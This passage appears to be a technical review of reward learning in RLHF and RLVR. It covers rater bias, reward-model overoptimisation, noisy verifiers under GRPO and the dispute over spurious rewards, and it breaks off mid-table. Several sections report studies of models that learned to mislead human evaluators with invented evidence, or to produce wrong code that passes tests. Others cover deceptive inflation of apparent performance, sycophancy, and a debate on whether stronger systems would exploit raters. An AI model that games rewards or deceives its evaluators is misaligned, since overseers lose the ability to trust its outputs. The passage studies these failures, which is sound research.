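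P(raters prefer A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two responses have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% probability of being preferred. A response that leads by 1 has a 73% probability, and one that leads by 2 has 88%. The loss for each comparison is −ln of the probability that the reward model gave to the raters' choice. A comparison shows which response the raters preferred but not why, a limitation that Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee stress in *Alignment Tampering* (2026).

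The third step trains the model to maximise its average score minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model, which measures how far the new model has moved. The divergence is the average of ln(new probability / original probability) over responses drawn from the new model. If the new model always gives a response that the original gave 1% of the time, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Best-of-n sampling is a simpler method that leaves the model unchanged, draws n responses and returns the one with the highest score.

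### Why validation favours the bias

Suppose raters see two equally good answers and choose the longer one 62% of the time. An unbiased reward model gives both answers the same score, so it predicts 50% and has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. A reward model that scores the longer answer 0.49 higher predicts 62%, and its loss is

−0.62 · ln 0.62 − 0.38 · ln 0.38 = 0.664

The biased model also predicts 62% of the choices correctly instead of 50%. As with the faulty scale, held-out comparisons from the same raters share the bias, so the biased model scores better on both validation loss and accuracy.

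Training against this score then increases the bias. As with the majority reward described earlier, full optimisation multiplies the odds of a response by e^(lead/β), where the lead is its advantage in score. With β = 0.1, a lead of 0.49 multiplies the odds by about 134. A model that originally gave the longer answer half of the time would give it 99% of the time after training, although the raters chose it in only 62% of comparisons.

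### Random swaps and a few hundred consistent pairs

Random errors in comparisons change a reward model's rankings much less. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons, after swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of pairs. Swapping 10% of the pairs lowered the reward model's accuracy in ranking responses by only 0.9 percentage points. Accuracy fell to chance level only when half of the pairs were swapped.

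The average gap in score between preferred and rejected responses shrank much sooner. For a model with 86 million parameters, it halved when 16% of the pairs were swapped. For one with 2 billion, it halved at 33%.

The Bradley–Terry formula explains why the two measures differ. If raters prefer A to B 80% of the time, A's lead in score is ln 4, or 1.39. Randomly swapping 22% of the labels lowers the recorded share to 67% and halves the lead to ln 2, or 0.69. But as with other randomly flipped labels, A still scores higher as long as fewer than half of them are wrong, and accuracy depends only on which of the two scores higher.

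A smaller gap still matters, because other influences on the score can more easily outweigh it. Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, used the corrupted reward models to select among them, and scored the selected responses with the reward model trained on unswapped labels. Selection improved these scores less as the share of swapped labels grew, and not at all at 50%. The corrupted models' own scores for the selected responses always rose with the number of candidates, because the highest of many scores is on average above the highest of a few.

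The damage also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps in score nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping them on the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Raters probably make more mistakes on close pairs, so tests with random swaps may understate the harm.

Errors that all favour the same feature need far less data to have an effect. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, started from about 71,600 comparisons and removed every example that contained bold text or lists. They then added a few pairs of responses that differed only in formatting, with the formatted version marked as preferred. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 other such pairs for each format. An unbiased model should favour the formatted version about half the time.

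| Share of added pairs | Favoured bold text | Favoured lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The last row corresponds to at most about 500 pairs. So few pairs can have such a large effect because the rest of the data no longer contained any lists, which left these pairs as the only evidence about lists. The effect depends on their share of that evidence rather than their share of all comparisons. Ordinary datasets contain other evidence about formatting, so the same number of biased pairs would probably have less effect there.

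In nearly 50,000 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users judge anonymous models, 39% of the preferred responses contained lists, compared with 32% of the rejected ones. The preferred responses were also longer, averaging 192 words against 160. These figures don't prove that people are biased towards lists or length, because better answers may need more words and structure. The evidence of bias is stronger for GPT-4 Turbo, which researchers often use in place of human raters. When Zhang and colleagues gave it pairs that differed only in formatting, it favoured bold text in 89.5% of cases and lists in 76%.

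Removing one bias can leave others in place. Zhang and colleagues also tested a reward model that its developers had retrained on data designed to counter several known biases, but not formatting bias. Its preference for lists had risen from 68.5% to 84%.

### How stable the ratings are

People sometimes give a rating without a settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such ratings in two public datasets with scales that run to 100. In PRISM, a dataset of chatbot response ratings, they compared 683 pairs of near-identical items that the same person had rated. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these pairs. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

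In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. The headline figure of 36% inconsistent is too high as a measure of error, because more than half of the pairs of requests differed in meaning, and one request in each of those pairs should have been rated more harmful. Among pairs with the same meaning, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

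Ghafouri and colleagues argue that these variations don't average out over many raters, because they are skewed in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. But a person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may come partly from the limits of the scale. The link also doesn't show that the more consistent raters were right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or downweighting inconsistent raters would improve reward models.

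Wu tested stability differently. Fifty people each compared pairs of responses and then explained their choices. In 200 trials, the page that asked for the explanation presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and in 91% of these trials they did not object. This suggests that many of the preferences were weak, and that asking raters to explain their choices is a poor check on them. The 91% figure is not an error rate for labels, since a normal annotation system records the original click.

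### Wrong answers that look right

Raters can also be confidently wrong, and their errors matter more once a model trains on the raters' approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this on two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program. They recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 programmers, who had ten minutes per program and could run tests. Both groups were paid more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

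For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained one model against a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments, and a second model against a reward model based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They had observed that evaluators mostly relied on simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. The last two columns of the table cover items that the model got wrong both before and after training.

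| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific judgements | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. A designer who relied on the evaluators would have thought the models were steadily improving. After training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and contained more convincing invented evidence. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the outputs became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often, so the problem was the reward, not the training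 method. Evaluators with more time might have caught more of the errors. Rewarding approval can also encourage flattery, as OpenAI found with an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

In other cases, raters correctly judge what they see but don't see everything. Lang, Foote and colleagues extend the theory of RLHF to this situation in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). They assume that raters form a belief about what happened and compare behaviours by how good they believe each one was, with the usual random errors. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model then learns how good each behaviour appears to the raters, and training selects the behaviour that appears best.

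Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the resulting system must show at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, the system makes its performance look better than it is. In overjustification, it sacrifices real performance to make a good impression. For example, a cleaning robot that raters watch through one camera could push dirt out of view, which is deceptive inflation, or waste time carrying each piece of rubbish past the camera, which is overjustification.

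If designers know what the raters can see and how they form beliefs, they can account for this when they infer the reward. Lang and colleagues show that the comparisons then sometimes determine the true value of every behaviour, up to a constant added to all of them. In other realistic cases, several different rewards fit the same comparisons, and more feedback of the same kind wouldn't show which is right. For instance, if the raters never learn anything about the floor behind the sofa, their choices can't show how much they care about dirt there.

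### Biases that accompany good answers

A reward model can acquire a bias that none of its raters has. Hahm and colleagues demonstrated this with a language model they had trained to link quality to an irrelevant word. When a prompt contained "can you", the model wrote either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst became a training pair for the reward model.

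When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 ranked the one without the word "AI" higher in 79.4% of cases. Yet the reward model trained on its rankings scored the answer with "AI" higher in 76.9% of similar pairs. The word was a good predictor of the ranking in the training data, because only the preferred response contained it in 41% of pairs, and only the rejected response did in 0.1%. Human raters' rankings had a similar imbalance, at 36% and 1.3%. Reinforcement learning against the reward model raised the share of responses with "AI" from 19% to 100%.

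Best-of-n sampling made the word more common even with four independent reward models that all preferred answers without it when the content was similar. This happened because the better responses usually contained the word. When Hahm and colleagues removed the difference in quality between answers with and without the word, it did not become more common.

Hahm and colleagues also used the biased comparisons to train two ordinary language models that did not link the word "AI" to quality, which separated the reward model's bias from the language model's own habits. The share of responses containing "AI" rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other, much smaller increases than in the model built to make that link. The researchers leave open whether such links arise in normal training.

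Existing remedies that reduced the bias also limited the gains in answer quality. With two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features, the share of responses containing "AI" reached at most 59% and 67%, but the trained models beat the original in only 64% and 70% of comparisons. With a third, the share reached 100% and the trained model won more than 90% of comparisons. Collecting new comparisons from the trained model and retraining eventually slowed the increase in responses containing "AI", but it also slowed the gains in quality.

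### Overoptimisation

The errors above come from the raters or the responses they compare, but a reward model also makes its own errors because it learns from a limited number of comparisons. To measure the consequences, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these pairs to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and treated the large one's scores as the true reward.

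They described the results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n sampling, the true reward, measured from its starting level, follows

R = d · (a − b · d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. The first term is the gain from selecting better responses, and the second is the growing cost of the reward model's errors. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, chosen for simple arithmetic, the true reward peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, is back to zero at d = 10, and is negative beyond that. The small reward model's own score keeps rising. This pattern is called overoptimisation.

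Best-of-n sampling increases d slowly, because the divergence is only ln n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives a d of 2.4, and the largest test, with 60,000 responses, reached 3.2. Reaching a d of 5 would take about 200 billion responses. For the true reward to peak within the tested range, b must be at least about 0.16 times a. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

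For reinforcement learning, the best-fitting formula was d · (a − b · ln d). The two methods are hard to compare by d, because reinforcement learning moves the model much further for the same improvement. With both methods, larger reward models had a smaller b. A KL penalty stopped the model earlier but did not improve the true reward at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

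They also considered whether random error could explain the decline. Suppose the learned score is the true reward plus independent noise, and the two are normally distributed with equal variance. A response that scores 2 above the mean then has an expected true reward 1 above the mean, because noise accounts for half of the difference on average. Selecting more strongly for high scores still raises the true reward, but only half as fast as the score, so this kind of noise reduces the gain but cannot cause a decline.

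A decline requires a different kind of error. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation produces responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the data, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on preference comparisons, using the model's own probabilities in place of a reward model's score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits such methods when GPT-4's judgements stand in for the true reward. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline in this measure and may have made it worse.

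Collecting more comparisons delays the problem, but the benefit grows slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) analysed a simplified case in which true rewards are independent and normally distributed. They proved that with M comparisons and a KL divergence of K, the true reward can rise by at most about √(2 · min(ln M, K)) standard deviations. Once K exceeds ln M, moving the model further adds risk without raising this limit. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000, a factor of 500, raises √(ln M) by only 40%.

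Their experiments, in which a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels, agree with this slow growth. For the smallest reward model, ln M explained 99.0% of the variation and √(ln M) explained 99.2%, so the experiments can't always establish the exact form of the growth. The trend persisted when a third of the labels were randomly wrong. Neither the proof nor the experiments include raters whose errors are biased in one direction.

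### Low average error does not guarantee a good policy

Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that the learned reward converges to the true one as comparisons accumulate, if the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The proof also shows that a policy that simply maximises the learned reward can still fail. A pessimistic version, which gives lower scores where the data leave more uncertainty, succeeds if the comparisons adequately cover the responses that matter.

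A reward model can look accurate on random pairs of responses and still choose badly when it picks the best of many. Suppose one response in 1,000 is worthless but gets a score 5 points too high, which puts it above all the others, and every other score is exact. The average error is 0.005. A test on random pairs would include the faulty response in about 0.2% of cases, so accuracy would look almost perfect. But best-of-n sampling picks the faulty response whenever it is among the candidates, which happens about 1% of the time with 10 candidates and 63% of the time with 1,000.

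Best-of-n sampling can't make any response more than n times as likely as before, so the average error after selection is at most n times the original error. With n = 10, an original error of 0.005 can grow to at most 0.05. More generally, a small average error on the original model's responses is reassuring only if the new model doesn't make any inaccurately scored response much more likely. Pessimism helps where comparisons are scarce, but not against a bias that raters show in thousands of comparisons, because that much consistent data leaves the reward model with little uncertainty to penalize.

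### How much harm should biased ratings do?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, included rater error in a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. He argues that raters' errors are regular and easy to describe, so the best predictor of their ratings also predicts their errors. He claims that a system that learned and maximised such a predictor perfectly would kill the raters. Better learning wouldn't help, because the problem is in what the ratings measure.

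In a fictional dialogue, the blogger Zack Davis questioned the last step. He cited the finding, described earlier, that networks can learn to recognise digits even when a large majority of the labels are noisy, and asked why biased ratings should do more than slightly reduce performance.

The digit experiments don't settle this, because their label errors were unrelated to what each image looked like. When errors follow a feature the learner can detect, a very small number can be enough for it to learn them, as when a few hundred pairs taught a reward model to favour lists. The evidence supports Yudkowsky on this point, since reward models learn regular errors and optimisation amplifies them.

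The result need not be catastrophic, and Davis gives further reasons for this. The robotic hand learned everything from its reward, whereas a language model gets most of its abilities from text written by people, and RLHF then changes it only moderately. In a 2020 experiment he cites, a little optimisation produced summaries that people preferred, but much more made them worse, so designers could notice the problem and stop. He also argues that reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that has already earned rewards, rather than searching all possible behaviour for the highest rating.

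A reply on Yudkowsky's side is that raters' mistakes are not hard to predict, and that training on human text makes this easier. On this view, the absence of threats or bribes from current models proves little, because subtler tricks work better on raters. Another objection in the same reply is that nobody had shown mathematically why a small KL divergence should limit anything people care about.

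Adapting the proof by Aouad and colleagues answers part of that objection. If the true value of the original model's responses is normally distributed, a policy at a KL divergence of K nats from that model can't be worse on average by more than the square root of 2K standard deviations, the same limit as for improvement. At 10 nats, the limit is about 4.5 standard deviations. But this limit assumes a normal distribution, in which extreme harm is vanishingly rare. If the original model gives a disastrous response once in 10,000 cases, a policy that always gives that response can have a divergence of only 9.2 nats.

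The losses measured so far are much milder. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, accuracy stayed about the same while people got worse at judging it, and in Hahm and colleagues' main experiment the answers improved even as the bias grew. Yudkowsky's claim concerns far more capable systems, so it matters more whether more capable models exploit raters more. Gao and colleagues found almost the same amount of overoptimisation in language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. That is some evidence for Davis, but it covers only two sizes, and the rater was another network, without the human weaknesses that a more capable model might learn to exploit.

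## Automatic checkers that err at random (2025 and 2026)

For some tasks, designers don't need raters because a program can check the result. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic checker, called a verifier, scores each response 1 or 0. For mathematics, it usually extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key. For programming, it runs the code on a set of tests. The verifier can also be a language model that judges whether a response agrees with the reference answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek popularised the method in 2025 with its reasoning model R1. Gupta and Joshi note that the rewards take little computation, and that researchers widely assumed they would be hard to game.

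Verifiers make mistakes in both directions. A false positive rewards a wrong response, and a false negative rejects a right one.

### How GRPO turns verdicts into updates

Most RLVR systems use GRPO, the group-based method described earlier, or a close variant. If the verifier gives response i in a group the reward r_i, the credit for that response is

A_i = (r_i − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

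Training then makes responses with positive credit more likely and those with negative credit less likely.

Suppose two of eight responses are right. If the verifier judges all eight correctly, each right response gets a credit of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If the verifier rejects one of the right responses, that response's credit drops to −0.38 and the other's rises to +2.65. If the verifier instead accepts one wrong response along with the two right ones, all three get +1.29.

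The normalisation adds its own bias, even when every verdict is correct. Part of it comes from groups in which every response fails, as described earlier, and another part comes from dividing by the standard deviation. If a share p of the model's responses to a question are wrong, the standard deviation in a large group is √(p(1 − p)), so right and wrong responses differ in credit by 1/√(p(1 − p)). This difference is 2 when half the responses are wrong and about 10 when 1% or 99% are wrong. GRPO therefore gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves. Raising accuracy from 98% to 99% on one question counts as much as raising it from 50% to about 54% on another, so training doesn't maximise average accuracy.

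Some versions also divide each response's contribution by its length. A wrong response with a credit of −0.5 then contributes −0.005 per token if it has 100 tokens but −0.0005 if it has 1,000, so training discourages wrong responses less when they are long. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops both divisions.

### How often verifiers are wrong

A single number, the Youden index, summarises how well a verifier separates right responses from wrong ones. If FP is the share of wrong responses it accepts and FN the share of right responses it rejects, then

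J = 1 − FP − FN

A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that ignores the response has a J of 0. The table uses rates that Gupta and Joshi collected. The first two rows are for MATH-500.

| Verifier | Wrong responses accepted | Right responses rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer matcher | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

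Answer matchers mostly err by rejecting right answers written in an unexpected form. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 12/36 where the key has 1/3. In mathematics, such matchers accept 86% to 93% of right answers on average, but in general science only 35% to 58%. Four configurations of common mathematics verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten but equivalent answers.

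Judging models more often accept wrong answers than reject correct ones, though AceMath-7B-RM is an exception. Tests for code can err either way. The original tests of MBPP, a set of short Python problems, accepted 15.3% of programs that a larger set of tests rejected, and about half of those programs were actually wrong. Of the repair tests written by language models, 61.9% were defective and rejected a known correct solution.

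An audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were correct. This widely cited figure is easy to misread as the share of correct responses that the verifier rejects, which also depends on how often the model is right. If the verifier accepts no wrong answers, the figure implies that it rejects 16% of correct responses when the model is right 80% of the time, and 63% when the model is right 50% of the time.

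### Why random errors can leave the outcome unchanged

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how a verifier's random errors affect GRPO. They consider a single question to which a share p of the model's responses are wrong. The verifier accepts right responses with probability 1 − FN and wrong ones with probability FP, so the average reward is

q = (1 − FN) · (1 − p) + FP · p = (1 − FN) − J · p

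The rewards are all 0 or 1, so their standard deviation σ is √(q(1 − q)). Subtracting q from each kind's acceptance probability and dividing by σ gives the average credits:

- for a right response, J · p / σ;
- for a wrong response, −J · (1 − p) / σ.

The gap between them is J/σ. The policy gradient multiplies this gap by p(1 − p) to give the change in the log-odds of a wrong response. Converting log-odds back to a probability multiplies it by p(1 − p) again. With a learning rate of η, each step therefore changes p by about

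−η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the share of wrong responses rises or falls. If J is above 0, the share falls towards zero. If J is 0, the share has no tendency to move, and if J is below 0, it rises until the model is always wrong.

Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of wrong responses and rejects 30% of right ones, so J = 0.5. When half the responses are wrong, q is 0.45 and σ is 0.497, so the credit gap is about 1.0, compared with 2.0 for a perfect verifier. The model learns half as fast but still moves towards giving only right answers.

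Rad and colleagues conclude that such errors affect the rate of learning but not its end point, and estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. That estimate is accurate only while about half of the responses are wrong. By their formula, reducing the wrong share from 50% to 10% takes 2.4 times as many steps as with a perfect verifier, and reducing it to 1% takes about five times as many. The slowdown grows because a perfect verifier gives nearly uniform rewards once most responses are right, so σ is small and a rare wrong response gets a large penalty. False negatives keep the rewards varied, so σ stays near 0.46 in this example and the same wrong response gets a much smaller penalty.

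The result depends on several assumptions:

- The chance of a verifier error depends only on whether the response is right, not on anything else in it. Errors that a model can learn to trigger break this assumption and have quite different effects.
- The model sometimes answers the question correctly. If it never does, there is no right response to reinforce.
- The groups are large and the steps are small, so chance variation averages out.
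- Training doesn't penalise the model for moving away from its starting point.

With such a penalty, verifier errors also change the model's final error rate. Without division by σ, full optimisation multiplies the odds of a right response by e^(J/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.25, a model that starts with half of its responses wrong ends with 1.8% wrong under a perfect verifier but 11.9% wrong when J = 0.5, a gap that longer training would not close.

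### Tests with deliberately flipped rewards

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems and randomly changed the checker's verdicts at fixed rates. They used groups of eight answers and no penalty for moving away from the original model. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs after 1,410 steps.

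| False positives | False negatives | J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

As predicted, the model improved when J was positive, barely changed when it was 0, and got worse when it was negative. But the runs were too short to show that the noisy runs would eventually catch up with the clean one. Accuracy also fell much faster than the formula implies. At J = −0.1, it changed more than in the clean run, even though the initial credit gap was only about −0.2, compared with 3 for the clean run. Rad and colleagues suggest that some responses exceeded the length limit and automatically scored 0, which would add false negatives and lower J further.

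False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. The early stage of learning explains this better than the late stage does. Rad and colleagues relate it to the late stage, but according to their formula, false negatives slow that stage more. Initially about 87% of responses are wrong, so a verifier that accepts 70% of them gives most of its rewards to wrong responses, while one that only errs by rejecting right responses never rewards a wrong one. For very large groups, the formula gives an initial credit gap of 0.68 with false positives and 1.56 with false negatives. With groups of eight, the update is only about 25% larger with false negatives, because the verifier with false negatives accepts nothing in 73% of groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups.

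The best-known evidence that RLVR tolerates errors comes from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which reversed the rewards for a random share of the questions, so that right answers scored 0 and wrong ones scored 1. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 when rewards were reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% without reversals. When they were reversed on half of the questions, the model did not learn. These results fit the analysis if what the model learns on one question carries over to others, because the average J is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 with 40% reversed and 0 with half reversed.

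Random errors do more harm in other models and settings. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 30% of the questions, although the average J of 0.4 predicts only slower learning. In a different study, reversing the rewards for up to 15% of whole groups lowered the best validation reward by less than 2 points, but reversing them for 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One likely reason is that a group of eight correct responses normally has no effect on training, and still has none if all eight rewards are reversed together. If each reward has an independent 10% chance of being reversed, 57% of such groups contain at least one reversed reward and add noise to the update.

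The largest losses appear in a study that used a fixed number of passes through the data, penalized moving away from the original model, and did not limit how far a token's probability could change in one round. Random flips lowered its models' scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Restoring the limit raised the score with noisy rewards by about 6 points in a short test, so the set-up caused some of the loss. Training on noisy rewards can also harm other abilities. In one case that Gupta and Joshi cite, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on ARC-C, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%.

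### The dispute over spurious rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. The gain from random rewards is surprising because they have a J of 0 and so should teach a model nothing. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gain largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after its release. There are three competing explanations for these results.

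*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to a bias in GRPO's gradient. GRPO often trains several times on the same batch of responses, and stops moving a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set fraction, commonly 20%. Random credits are positive and negative equally often, so without this limit their effects would cancel on average. A token with a probability of 0.05 can reach both the lower limit of 0.04 and the upper limit of 0.06. But a token with a probability of 0.9 can reach only the lower limit, 0.72, because the upper limit would be 1.08 and no probability exceeds 1. On balance, such tokens become more likely, so training strengthens habits the model already has. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such habit is to reason by writing code, which may help it solve mathematics problems.

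Another possibility is that the model had seen the test problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8%. On a new benchmark that the models could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers inside the network where training seems to switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, its tests count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. Questions that the model had learned to solve would also meet that definition, so they are weak evidence that the model had seen the questions before.

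*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the clipping bias is too small to provide a useful signal, and that clipping under random rewards mainly makes the model's choices less varied, which helps if the model is already strong. It reports gains in models outside the Qwen family, which contamination of Qwen's data cannot explain. The paper also reports that its training problems do not appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, but the model could still have seen the test problems.

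Some of the gain may also come from a low starting score. If the untrained model often loses marks for badly formatted answers, training with even a poor reward can seem to improve its reasoning. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who reviewed the claims in this and other papers, argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained one given a few worked examples in its prompt.

These explanations could all be partly true. For example, a model probably gives a high probability to an answer it has memorised, and the clipping bias would then increase it further. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules, so they don't settle how much each factor contributes. A better test would train several model families on random rewards, with and without clipping, and evaluate them on problems published after the models were released. Until then, gains by Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 are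 weak evidence that a reward works, unless a random reward in the same set-up does clearly worse. This affects much of the research, since 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model.

### Answer keys that were less wrong than they seemed

Shao and colleagues also trained on answer keys meant to be wrong, and accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by about 24 points. The keys were answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that an automatic check had marked as wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined a random sample of 20 and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the dataset listed only one. In other cases, the check had not recognised the listed answer when it was written in a different form.

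Zhu and Kang then cleaned the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed all the valid answers to each problem, and a rule-based checker and GPT-5 compared the supposedly wrong keys with those answers. Zhu and Kang inspected samples of 100 by hand and revised GPT-5's instructions until they found no mistakes in a new sample. They removed the 16.4% of keys that were judged correct, which left 12,769 problems. More correct keys may remain, because if the true share were 16.4%, a sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct keys only about 1% of the time.

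The model scored lower after training on the remaining wrong keys than after training on correct ones, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME problems and 8.5 on AMC problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in the required box, so it probably learned little from the wrong keys beyond the expected format. With several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model. The drop in score grew with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

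The training reward, however, was 149% higher with wrong keys than with correct ones, because the wrong keys were mistakes that the model already tended to make. For the same reason, the errors don't behave like random flips. When the key is wrong, the verifier rejects every right response and accepts any response that repeats the recorded mistake. If 30% of the model's wrong responses repeat that mistake, J for that question is −0.3.

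Zhu and Kang call the earlier claims of robustness invalid, but their evidence covers only some of them. They tested random answer keys, each a whole number from 1 to 1,000, but did not repeat the experiment with random rewards. Training on the random keys left accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. Almost every response fails to match such a key, while a coin flip rewards half of them. Random rewards don't use an answer key, so correct answers among the keys cannot explain that experiment's 21.4-point gain. Zhu and Kang's results also don't contradict those of Lv and colleagues, who reversed rewards on randomly chosen questions instead of rewarding the model's most common mistakes.

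To study real human errors, Zhu and Kang used BIRD, a dataset in which people translated questions into database queries. They checked 600 training examples and found errors in 372 (62%). One person proposed each correction and another verified it. Zhu and Kang then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected examples separately. Although the training set was small, all five models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower on a test set with corrected answers when trained on the original examples.

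### Correcting the gradient for known error rates

If designers know a verifier's error rates, they can use the backward correction, as with noisy labels. For rewards of 0 and 1, Cai and colleagues replace each observed reward r with

(r − FP) / (1 − FP − FN)

For the verifier with 20% false positives and 30% false negatives, an observed reward of 1 becomes 1.6 and an observed reward of 0 becomes −0.4. Right responses then average 1 again, and wrong ones average 0.

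GRPO's normalisation would cancel this correction. The new rewards are the old ones multiplied by 2 and shifted down by 0.4. Subtracting the group average removes the shift, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor of 2, so every credit stays the same. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values directly as credits.

Their forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, FN. It gives each accepted response a credit of FN and each rejected one a credit of FN − 1, or 0.3 and −0.7 in the example. A right response then averages 0.7 · 0.3 − 0.3 · 0.7 = 0, and a wrong one 0.2 · 0.3 − 0.8 · 0.7 = −0.5. Right responses therefore contribute nothing to the average update, while wrong ones become less likely, which makes right ones more likely. The average update has the same direction as with a perfect verifier but is scaled down by the factor J.

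Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by sending a random share of the rejected responses to TinyV, a small language model that acts as a second verifier. Suppose the answer matcher accepts 400 responses and rejects 600. If TinyV checks 60 of the rejected responses and finds 12 correct, about 120 of the 600 are probably correct. The estimated false-negative rate is then 120/(400 + 120), or 23%.

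The table gives their results with real verifiers as average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. In the column for second checks alone, training uses TinyV's verdicts as rewards for the responses TinyV rechecks and does not correct the gradient.

| Model | Untrained | Answer matcher | Language model as judge | Matcher with second checks | Second checks and forward correction |
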